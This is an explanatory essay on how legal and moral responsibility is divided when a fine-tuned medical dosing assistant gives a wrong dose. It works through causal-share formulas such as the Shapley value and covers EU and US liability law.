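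Both conclusions are reasonable if we ask which changes a developer can foresee. It can't be expected to know that a clinic will mislabel its patients' weights, but it does know that customers will adapt its model for medicine, and it knows from published research that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Yet companies that offer fine-tuning as a service usually don't repeat the costly safety training afterwards. According to *SafeTuneBed*, they implicitly assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

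The developer should therefore warn its customers and give them tests to run after fine-tuning. Those tests would probably not have caught the wrong units, so the developer deserves little or no blame for the overdose. It would deserve much more blame if the medical version had begun helping people to poison themselves because fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

### When anyone can download the model

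Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download, copy and change them. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers modify it, correct faults later and cut off anyone who misuses it. Ramakrishnan points out that developers lose these powers over a model once they release it openly. If responsibility depended only on control at the time of the harm, developers of open models would bear almost no responsibility.

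But the developer chose to give up control, knowing it couldn't get it back. We should judge that decision by what the developer knew at the time, including how easily others could remove the safeguards. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) rejects the idea that openness by itself makes generative AI ethical or legal. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares special treatment for open models to the discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits. Giving a model away may benefit the public, but the developer still has to take care.

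AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* takes the opposing view. It criticises a fixation on model safeguards as "silver bullets" and argues that the resulting reforms would discourage open development of the most advanced models. Openness does have benefits. Ramakrishnan notes that it lets outside researchers inspect a model and may keep a few companies from dominating the market. These benefits can justify some risk, but they don't justify releasing an untested model.

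Open release also gives more responsibility to whoever downloads the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that reuse publicly available fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training, often with incomplete information about how the supplier made them. These organisations can still decide whether to use, block or try to repair a model. A hospital that downloaded a free dosing model would have to run the tests it might otherwise expect a paid supplier to run.

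### Three grounds for assigning duties

Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators allocate responsibility by each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", while the regulated organisation that uses the AI remains the main responsible party. Control matters here mostly because it allows someone to prevent harm, so the grounds to compare are contribution, knowledge and preventive capacity. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi put preventive capacity in economic terms by asking who could have avoided an accident most cheaply.

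The table applies all three to the wrong dose.

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Sold the faulty records | Could have seen that the weights were implausible | A quick check of the units |
| Model developer | Supplied the general model | Knew that customers might adapt it badly, but not about this fault | Warnings and general tests; checking every customer's data would be very expensive |
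| Fine-tuner | Built the faulty version | Knew that doctors would rely on it and that nobody had tested its doses | One comparison with a standard table |
| Hospital | Removed the pharmacist's check | Knew the check was gone, but perhaps not that the test was missing | A pharmacist's time for every dose |
| Doctor | Approved the dose | Depends on how well the doctor knew the drug | Looking up unfamiliar doses |

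Contribution alone is a poor basis for ranking the parties' responsibility. All five helped cause the overdose, and the clinic that first mislabelled the weights may have contributed as much as any of them. But the clinic was keeping records for its own use and could hardly have foreseen the assistant. A party's contribution is a good reason to ask it for an explanation, but isn't enough to blame it.

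Knowledge is a better basis for blame, if it includes what a party should have known. Otherwise, companies could avoid blame by not looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability can already discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The data provider may never have noticed the wrong units, but a company that sells medical data should have checked and seen that a typical adult in its records weighed about 75 "pounds", roughly as much as a ten-year-old child.

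The cheapest way to prevent harm depends on which harm we mean. Suppose that, without any checks, the assistant would recommend 100 dangerous doses a year at the hospital, ten of them because of the wrong units. These invented figures compare three precautions over one year:

| Precaution | Cost | Dangerous doses prevented | Cost per dose prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider checks the units | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
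| Fine-tuner tests the assistant against a dosing table | $5,000 | 60 | $83 |
| Hospital pharmacist checks every dose | $150,000 | 80 | $1,875 |

The data provider could have fixed the unit error alone most cheaply, for $1,000 compared with $5,000. For dangerous doses in general, the fine-tuner's test is slightly better value, because it also finds errors unrelated to units. The test would still leave 40 dangerous doses a year. A pharmacist who caught four out of five of those would prevent another 32, at about $4,700 each. That is cheap if the alternative is a serious injury, so the hospital should have kept the pharmacist even if the fine-tuner had run the test.

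Looking only at who could most easily have prevented the harm can also give absurd results. A patient could easily ask whether a dose was normal, but nobody would blame a patient who didn't. Some precautions also do harm that is easy to overlook. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse too often, and people who needed the information wouldn't get it.

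All three grounds count against the fine-tuner. It built the faulty version, knew that nobody had tested the doses, and could have found the error for a few thousand dollars. The data provider contributed just as directly and could have fixed this error even more cheaply, but it may have known less about how anyone would use its records. The hospital's precaution would have cost the most of the three, but the hospital knew that it had removed a check that patients depended on.

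The grounds for responsibility conflict most over the doctor, who took the last step before the patient received the drug. The doctor looks as responsible as anyone if we consider only contribution, but if we consider knowledge, the answer depends on how familiar the drug was. Looking up one dose takes a minute, but if doctors had to look up every dose, the hospital would have little reason to buy the assistant. A sensible rule would require doctors to check doses that are unfamiliar or look unusual, and the hospital would have to give them time to do it.

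## Calculating shares, and what the numbers leave out

If the patient who received the wrong dose wins $600,000 in compensation, the data provider, the fine-tuner and the hospital may each have to pay part of it. Economists and computer scientists have proposed formulas for dividing the compensation. Most calculate each contributor's causal share, meaning how much of the outcome that contributor accounts for, and are meant to improve on a simpler test that courts already use.

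### The but-for test

A court usually begins by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault. If so, the fault was not a cause. This approach gives a sensible answer for the wrong dose. Correct units would have produced a correct dose, and either the fine-tuner's test or a pharmacist's check would probably have caught the error, so all three faults were causes.

The test fails when several faults would each have been enough to cause the harm. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two campers who each neglect a campfire. The fires merge and burn down a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. The lodge would have burned even if one camper had been careful, so neither is responsible under the test. In another example, three people lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain.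 Any two of them could have moved it, so no one person's push was necessary.

The test can also single out one party unfairly. Suppose three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 units kills the fish. Without the first firm the total would have been 60 and the fish would have lived, but without either of the others it would have been 80, which is still enough to kill them. Under the test, only the first firm is responsible, although its 50 units would have been harmless alone.

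If mislabelled records, a programming mistake by the fine-tuner and a wrong setting at the hospital would each have produced a dangerous dose on its own, all three companies in the AI supply chain could use the campers' excuse that the patient would have come to harm without them. Under the NESS test, a fault is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. All three faults would count as causes, as they do for the campers and the firms at the pond, but the test doesn't measure how much each contributed.

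### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that party's act to decide the outcome. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter's ballot would have decided the result only if five others had switched sides, making it 6–5, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would score 1. If three faults were each enough to cause a dangerous dose, any one of them would have made the difference only without the other two, so each scores 1/3.

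These numbers are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. The six voters in the 6–5 election each score 1, for a total of 6. In the original wrong-dose case, where all three faults were necessary, the data provider, the fine-tuner and the hospital also score 1 each, so the scores don't help in dividing $600,000 among them. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

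Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster as *k* grows. The choice matters to anyone using the number itself, because each of the 11 voters would score 1/32 under this alternative instead of 1/6. There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in roughly this way, and *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes the match as qualitative. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that the exact value may mean nothing even when the ranking is useful. People should probably use the measure for ranking at most.

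### Blame and belief

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the live bullet was his, so all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

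When the fine-tuner skipped the test, it might have thought there was an 80% chance that the data was fine, a 15% chance that the data was faulty but a pharmacist would catch the wrong doses, and a 5% chance that the data was faulty and nobody would catch them. Skipping the test would cause harm only in the last situation, so the fine-tuner would score 1 there and 0 in the other two. Its degree of blame would then be 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.05.

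A careful firm would have asked the hospital, learned that pharmacists no longer checked each dose, and put the chance of uncaught errors at 20%, which gives a degree of blame of 0.2. If we use what the fine-tuner knows now, after the overdose, the degree of blame is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated all three states of knowledge as relevant. The formula works with any of them, so the person using it has to decide whether to judge the fine-tuner by what it believed, what it should have believed or what it learned later.

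A score of 0.05 can also look like a minor failing, even though a 5% chance of overdosing patients is a very serious risk. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. A later measure by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner takes how much someone thought they could have reduced the chance of harm and scales it down according to the cost of acting differently.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows that, under this later measure, each member of a group can get almost no blame for harm the group caused. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each thinks that holding back would achieve nothing. They all overfish and the fish die out, but each fisherman's degree of blame is close to 0. Firms in a supply chain could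 reason the same way if each were sure that the others would let errors through.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group's blame, which depends on how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate. They then use the Shapley value to divide this blame among the members.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced this formula in 1953 to divide what a group achieves together. To use it for harm, we imagine adding the faults one at a time, note how much extra harm each one brings, and average over every possible order. If there are *n* parties and *v*(*S*) is the harm that the faults in a group *S* would cause by themselves, party *i*'s share is

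φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where |*S*| is the number of parties in *S* and the sum covers every group that does not include *i*.

Suppose we somehow know how many wrong doses per 10,000 uses the dosing assistant would recommend and patients would receive with each combination of faults. The figures are invented.

| Faults present | Wrong doses per 10,000 uses |
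|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Fine-tuner only | 2 |
| Data provider only | 10 |
| Hospital only | 1 |
| Fine-tuner and data provider | 20 |
| Fine-tuner and hospital | 5 |
| Data provider and hospital | 30 |
| All three | 60 |

The faults make each other worse. Mislabelled records cause 10 wrong doses if the fine-tuner runs its test and the hospital keeps its pharmacist, but 60 if neither does. The three faults can be added in six different orders.

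| Order | Fine-tuner adds | Data provider adds | Hospital adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner, provider, hospital | 2 | 18 | 40 |
| Fine-tuner, hospital, provider | 2 | 55 | 3 |
| Provider, fine-tuner, hospital | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Provider, hospital, fine-tuner | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Hospital, fine-tuner, provider | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| Hospital, provider, fine-tuner | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| **Average** | **13** | **29.5** | **17.5** |

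The averages add up to 60. Of the $600,000, the fine-tuner would pay $130,000, the data provider $295,000 and the hospital $175,000.

Removing one fault at a time from the complete set can assign too much blame, though it may seem more natural. Without the fine-tuner's fault, wrong doses fall from 60 to 30, so its share would be 30. The same method gives the data provider 55 and the hospital 40. These shares add up to 125, more than twice the actual harm, because any wrong dose that needed two or three faults is counted in full for each of them. The parties would pay $1.25 million for a $600,000 loss. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) makes the same general criticism and proposes another method, average participation, which never assigns too much blame but doesn't guarantee that the shares will add up to the total.

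The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, parties with identical contributions must get equal shares, and a party's share must not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises. These conditions are reasonable for dividing compensation, but blame need not add up to a fixed total. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour nobody can divide among its ingredients.

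The Shapley value often differs from Chockler and Halpern's measure, as the earlier examples show.

| Case | Faults that pass the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires, either enough | None | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three people, any two can move the car | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Pond with 50, 30 and 30 units | The first firm's | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
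| Three faults, all necessary | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |

The names can also cause confusion. *Who is Responsible?* (2024), which divides responsibility for safety violations among autonomous agents, uses "degree of responsibility" for a Shapley share. Anyone who reads that a company's degree of responsibility is 0.5 needs to know which formula produced it.

The last row also raises a problem for dividing the $600,000. The shares of 13, 29.5 and 17.5 describe wrong doses in general. If this patient's overdose required all three faults, each contributor's Shapley share of that injury is one third, or $200,000. The data provider would pay $95,000 less than under the first calculation, and the fine-tuner $70,000 more. Shares based on rates seem better suited to an insurance fund that pays for many overdoses, while equal shares seem better suited to a single case where investigators have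 established exactly what happened.

### Two firms or one

The shares also depend on how many parties we count. Suppose the data provider was two firms, one that left out the unit of weight and another that guessed "pounds" instead of asking. Neither mistake would have done any harm without the other. The seven rates in the table stay the same if we treat the two mistakes together as the data provider's fault, but there are now four parties to put in order.

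The two firms' shares total 37, or 18.5 each, compared with 29.5 for a single provider. The fine-tuner's share falls from 13 to 10.2 and the hospital's from 17.5 to 12.8, although neither did anything differently. The data fault now takes effect only when the second firm joins. On average that happens later in the order, when other faults are already present and the data fault can do more damage.

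If either firm's mistake would have been enough by itself, the effect reverses.

| Who supplied the data | Data firms in total | Fine-tuner | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 29.5 | 13 | 17.5 |
| Two firms, harmful only together | 37 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Two firms, either enough | 22 | 15.8 | 22.2 |

A data provider could exploit this by selling the same faulty records through two subsidiaries. Its bill would fall from $295,000 to $220,000, and the fine-tuner and the hospital would pay the difference. A judge could prevent this by treating companies with the same owner as one party, but nothing in the formula justifies doing so. Companies can also reduce their share by merging. If the fine-tuner and the hospital were one company, its share would be 27.5 instead of the combined 30.5 they carry separately.

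The number of rates required also grows quickly with the number of parties, from seven for three parties to more than a million for 20. Calculating the Shapley value can be impractical in general, so *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for losses that spread from one party to the next. Such a shortcut saves computing time, but somebody still has to find out how the faults interact.

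### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

Dividing responsibility assumes that somebody has it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study when the rules for making a decision can leave nobody individually responsible. They count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed a different one whatever everybody else did. The gap they study differs from Matthias's, which arises because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do.

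Their example is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires the president to give an order and two officers to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If one officer refuses to turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because none of the three alone could have guaranteed a launch.

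A hospital with two checks works in much the same way. Suppose a patient receives a drug only if the doctor approves the dose and then the pharmacist does too. If both approve an overdose, both are responsible. But if the doctor refuses a drug the patient needed, nobody is responsible by this definition, because the doctor could not have guaranteed that the pharmacist would approve it, and the pharmacist never got to decide.

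Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see the earlier decisions, a procedure always leaves somebody responsible if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events includes a point where one person can decide the outcome either way. A dean who could have decided alone but hands the question to a committee is therefore responsible for whatever the committee decides. That seems right for a hospital's managers too, if they could have rejected the assistant but left the choice to a committee.

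The definition of responsibility has to change when people lack some of the relevant information. If Bob draws one of two straws without knowing which is short, he could have drawn the other one, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for his choice. Naumov and Tao therefore require that people also know how to prevent the outcome. A doctor who cannot tell good doses from bad is in a similar position to Bob, but could refuse every dose. Naumov and Tao find that, with hidden information, the procedures without gaps fall strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship, so they have no equally simple rule for identifying these procedures.

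The opposite problem arises when a procedure makes several people responsible for the same outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of a bill that the US president vetoes and Congress then fails to pass over the veto. Either could have made it law, so each can blame the other. They prove that when people act in turn and know what the others have done, the only way to avoid shared responsibility is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group selects one person to decide alone. With only two people, one of them must have that power from the start.

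The hospital met that condition when it removed the pharmacist. The doctor alone then decided whether each patient received the dose, so the procedure neither left a gap in responsibility nor spread it. But the procedure was also more dangerous. Naumov and Tao regard spreading responsibility as generally undesirable. In medicine it is often worth accepting, because a second person who can stop a mistake protects the patient, even if the two later argue about who was responsible.

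A procedure can sometimes avoid both problems if people act in a suitable order. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a man and a woman in matching costumes. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for any failure. Changing the order does not always help. In many US states a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree, and a refusal by whichever goes first leaves nobody responsible.

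Jiang and Naumov also show that checking a procedure can be very hard, even when everyone acts once in a fixed order. Deciding whether it ever spreads responsibility is Π₂-complete, and deciding whether it ever leaves a gap is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for either. Π₂ questions ask whether, for every choice of one set of things, there is a suitable choice of another, and Π₃ questions add a further "for every". Surprisingly, checking for both problems together is only Π₂-complete. These results apply to procedures written as compact rules. Anyone can check a hospital's two approvals by hand, but twenty yes-or-no decisions have more than a million combinations.

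When nobody is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for that gap in responsibility. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories that each decide, one after the other, whether to dump 20 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 15 kilograms would kill the fish. If the first factory dumps, nobody counts as responsible for the deaths under the strict definition. The first factory could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, since the second might have dumped too, and by the second factory's turn it was too late to save them. But the first factory is responsible for the gap, because if it had held back, the second factory would clearly have been responsible for any deaths.

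Jiang and Naumov prove that, with *n* parties who each act once, repeating this step at most *n* times always finds somebody. The result is useful for organisations that forget to assign a job, such as a hospital where nobody has to watch for unusual doses. But this is a strange way to describe the factory, because a guarantee is too much to require before we hold someone responsible for a harm. Most people would say that a company that dumped enough poison to kill the fish was responsible for killing them, and the but-for test gives the same answer if the second factory dumped nothing.

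### Numbers that somebody has to supply

Calculating a share requires knowing what each party should have done. Ferey and Dehez set the harm to zero when nobody acts wrongly, which they call the "normal course of events". In the dosing example, this includes a pharmacist checking every dose. Suppose instead that hospitals normally had pharmacists check only high-risk drugs, and this drug was not one of them. The hospital would then not be at fault. One wrong dose per 10,000 would become an ordinary risk, and the other two parties would divide the remaining 59. The fine-tuner's share would rise from 13 to 17, the data provider's would rise from 29.5 to 42, and the hospital's would fall to zero.

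The baseline also keeps the model developer out of the calculation. Without its general model, there would have been no assistant to give wrong doses. If we treated supplying the model as a fourth fault that the other three needed, the developer's Shapley share would be about 20.7 out of 60, and it would pay more than $200,000 even though it did nothing wrong. The formula calculates a share for every contribution we include, so we have to decide first which contributions were faults.

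We must also decide what alternatives a party had. Halpern discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, where 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause, because its 13 units make no difference to the injury in either case. If the first could have discharged four units, the second is a cause, because adding its 13 units to those four would have been enough to cause the injury. So whether the second defendant counts as a cause can depend on whether the first could have discharged a smaller amount.

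The harm under each combination of faults is just as hard to establish, since only the combination that produced 60 wrong doses happened. Investigators could estimate some of the other rates. Retraining the assistant with correct weights would show roughly how many wrong doses remain without the data provider's fault. Finding out what a pharmacist would have caught is harder, because a pharmacist who knows about the investigation will probably be unusually careful. Even small errors in these rates change the shares. If the rate for the data provider and the hospital together were 40 instead of 30, the fine-tuner's share would fall from 13 to 9.7, and it would owe about $33,000 less.

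Even a perfect causal share does not measure fault. In the dosing example, the data provider has the largest share because its mistake did the most damage in combination with the others, and its share would be the same if it had mislabelled the records deliberately. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a second step in which a judge gives more weight to worse conduct. Suppose a careless driver causes $60,000 of harm and a careless surgeon treating the injury adds $40,000. The driver pays the first $60,000. They split the other $40,000 equally, since there would have been no operation without the accident. The driver therefore pays $80,000 in total and the surgeon $20,000. If the judge gives the surgeon's conduct three times as much weight as the driver's, the surgeon pays $30,000 and the driver $70,000.

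Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the two steps recommended in a leading summary of American injury law, dividing by causation and then by responsibility. They also limit the weights so that no party, or group of parties, pays less than the harm it would have caused alone or more than the harm its faults added to everybody else's.

These limits are fair, but they allow very different divisions. The hospital's share can be anything from 1 to 40 out of 60, or $10,000 to $400,000, and any division within the limits follows from some choice of weights. A judge would still have to decide how much worse it was to stop checking doses than to skip a test, and courts have their own ways of turning that decision into percentages.

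## Applying European and United States law

In an American injury case, the jury assigns a percentage of fault to each responsible party. Under European product-liability law, every liable company owes the injured person the full amount of damages, and the companies dispute their shares afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act gives the parties in a supply chain duties that apply before any harm occurs, and regulators can fine those who neglect them. The Act doesn't entitle an injured patient to compensation, but a patient claiming compensation under other laws can use a company's breach of a safety duty as evidence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

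### Duties under the AI Act

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The other main party is the deployer. In the dosing example, the hospital is the deployer, the fine-tuner is the provider of the assistant, and the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The data provider and the doctor have no separate role of this kind.

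Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. These systems include AI for hiring and credit decisions, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A dosing assistant would almost certainly qualify. Its provider must manage risks, test the system, allow for human oversight, and use training data that is as free of errors as possible. The fine-tuner's mislabelled records and missing test would both be hard to defend under these rules.

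The hospital's duties are lighter. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists following the provider's instructions, training staff, arranging human oversight, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. If the instructions required a pharmacist to check each dose, the hospital broke them. If they didn't, the hospital could argue that the doctor was the human overseer. That might satisfy the Act, although the doctor had little chance of spotting an error in an unfamiliar drug.

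Article 25 prevents companies from changing a system and leaving its original provider with the duties. A deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a hospital group might if it sold the assistant under its own brand.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by retraining the assistant to recommend doses for newborn babies.
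- It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up an office chatbot to recommend doses.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its safety assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Removing the pharmacist would not count, because it would change the hospital's procedures, not the software.

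The original provider must then give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable for a developer that wants to stay out of medicine, but a developer could also use it to sell to hospitals while refusing to help them. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system, other than certain free and open-source parts, must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access they will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of these two duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

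### When a fine-tuner becomes a model's provider

A separate test applies to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

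Few fine-tuners will come near this threshold. Researchers often estimate training computation as six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of medical records would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 50,000 times higher.

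The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, and anyone who knows the two figures can apply it. But it doesn't account for how dangerous the change is. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", which means checking whether a modification creates a new risk or makes an old one worse. Teichmann suggests considering how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether it now has a high-risk use. Either approach would be harder to apply but would cover more of the changes that affect risk.

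The dosing fine-tuner is the provider of the assistant regardless of how much computing it used, so the threshold does not affect its main duties. The gap is more serious when a company fine-tunes a model for medicine and publishes it without building a product. That company may be the provider of neither a new model nor a high-risk system, in which case most of the duties fall on whoever builds the product.

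### What applies now

The 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties that would have helped the patient. The European Union's reasons included delays in technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than it had expected.

| Starting date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of it, which the amendments softened |
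| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and other duties for providers of general-purpose models; models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; older systems must mark AI-generated content |
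| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, therefore, the model developer has duties under the Act that the fine-tuner and the hospital mostly do not yet have. Article 25 also takes effect only when the high-risk rules do. A dosing assistant already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt from those rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Meanwhile, the fine-tuner has to follow the EU's separate medical device rules, which already require manufacturers to manage risks and gather clinical evidence.

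### Strict liability for software

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, which means a manufacturer owes compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed, and that the defect caused the harm.

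The directive expressly covers software, including AI. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small businesses in Austria, compares an app maker's new legal position to a kettle manufacturer's. The maker can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates while it still controls the software. The rules do not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

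Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive provides much of the compensation that Matthias feared would be missing when nobody could predict what a learning machine would do. If his learning lift injured a passenger, the manufacturer could be liable without proof of fault. The manufacturer would not have to pay for the executive's missed meeting, because the directive covers physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a company's lost business.

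Several parties can be liable for the same injury:

- the manufacturer of the finished product;
- the maker of a defective component, including software, if the component made the product defective;
- a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it;
- the importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

Each liable company owes the patient the full amount. It cannot reduce that amount by showing that a hospital or another third party was also careless, but a court may reduce it if the patient was at fault. The company that pays can then recover money from the other liable companies under national law. A manufacturer loses this right against a very small software supplier if it waived the right in their contract. The waiver protects the supplier from being ruined by one claim, but the supplier can still owe the patient.

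Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive. They want the same changes to make someone a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the directive, which would give firms one test to learn. But if courts copied the Commission's computing threshold, almost no fine-tuner would be liable as the manufacturer of a modified model, so the test would also need to include the scanning for consequences.

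### Easier proof, and an unanswered question about data

Strict liability would help patients little if they had to find a defect in software they could not inspect, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence when the patient has a plausible case. This is a big change in some European countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts must also be able to make companies present the evidence in an understandable form, which might mean compiling a clear account of it instead of just handing over files.

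A court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of injury, the court also presumes that it caused the patient's injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

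These rules help patients who know little about the supply chain. A patient who can show that the assistant recommended 2.2 times the standard dose does not have to trace the fault to a clinic's mislabelled column. But if the fine-tuner never kept test records, it has none to withhold, so the first presumption may not help the patient. The medical-device rules would then matter more, because a court could presume a defect if the fine-tuner broke them.

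The directive leaves the data provider's position unclear. A component can be intangible, so a training dataset might count as one. But the directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. The data provider could argue that it sold information, while the fine-tuner could reply that the records became part of the assistant. The fine-tuner's argument seems better here, because nobody bought the records to read them. Until a court decides, though, neither company can be sure whether the patient could claim from the data provider.

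### Which countries have adopted the directive

National parliaments have to turn the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. By about August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve others had drafts, and there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Other countries may have finished since August, but Januschewsky reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had yet to send a bill to parliament.

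The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. An Austrian patient injured by a new AI product would have to rely on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might also have a claim against the state over the delay, but that would take much longer.

National laws will still differ after every country has adopted the directive. Most manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they supplied the product. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny them this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. The defence would not help whoever fine-tuned the dosing model in either country, because a comparison with an ordinary dosing table would have revealed the error. Each country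 also decides how to value pain and suffering, so the same overdose could lead to different awards.

### Comparative fault in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of either European law, and its injury law varies by state. Most claims in the dosing case would be for negligence, which requires proof that a party failed to take reasonable care. A patient might also bring a claim for a defective product, which can succeed without the same proof, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

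Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. If it finds the fine-tuner 50% at fault, the hospital 30% and the data provider 20% for a $600,000 loss, their shares are $300,000, $180,000 and $120,000. If the jury also finds the patient partly at fault, most states reduce the award, and many give nothing to a patient whose fault reaches about half. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, generally bar a negligence claim if the patient was at fault at all.

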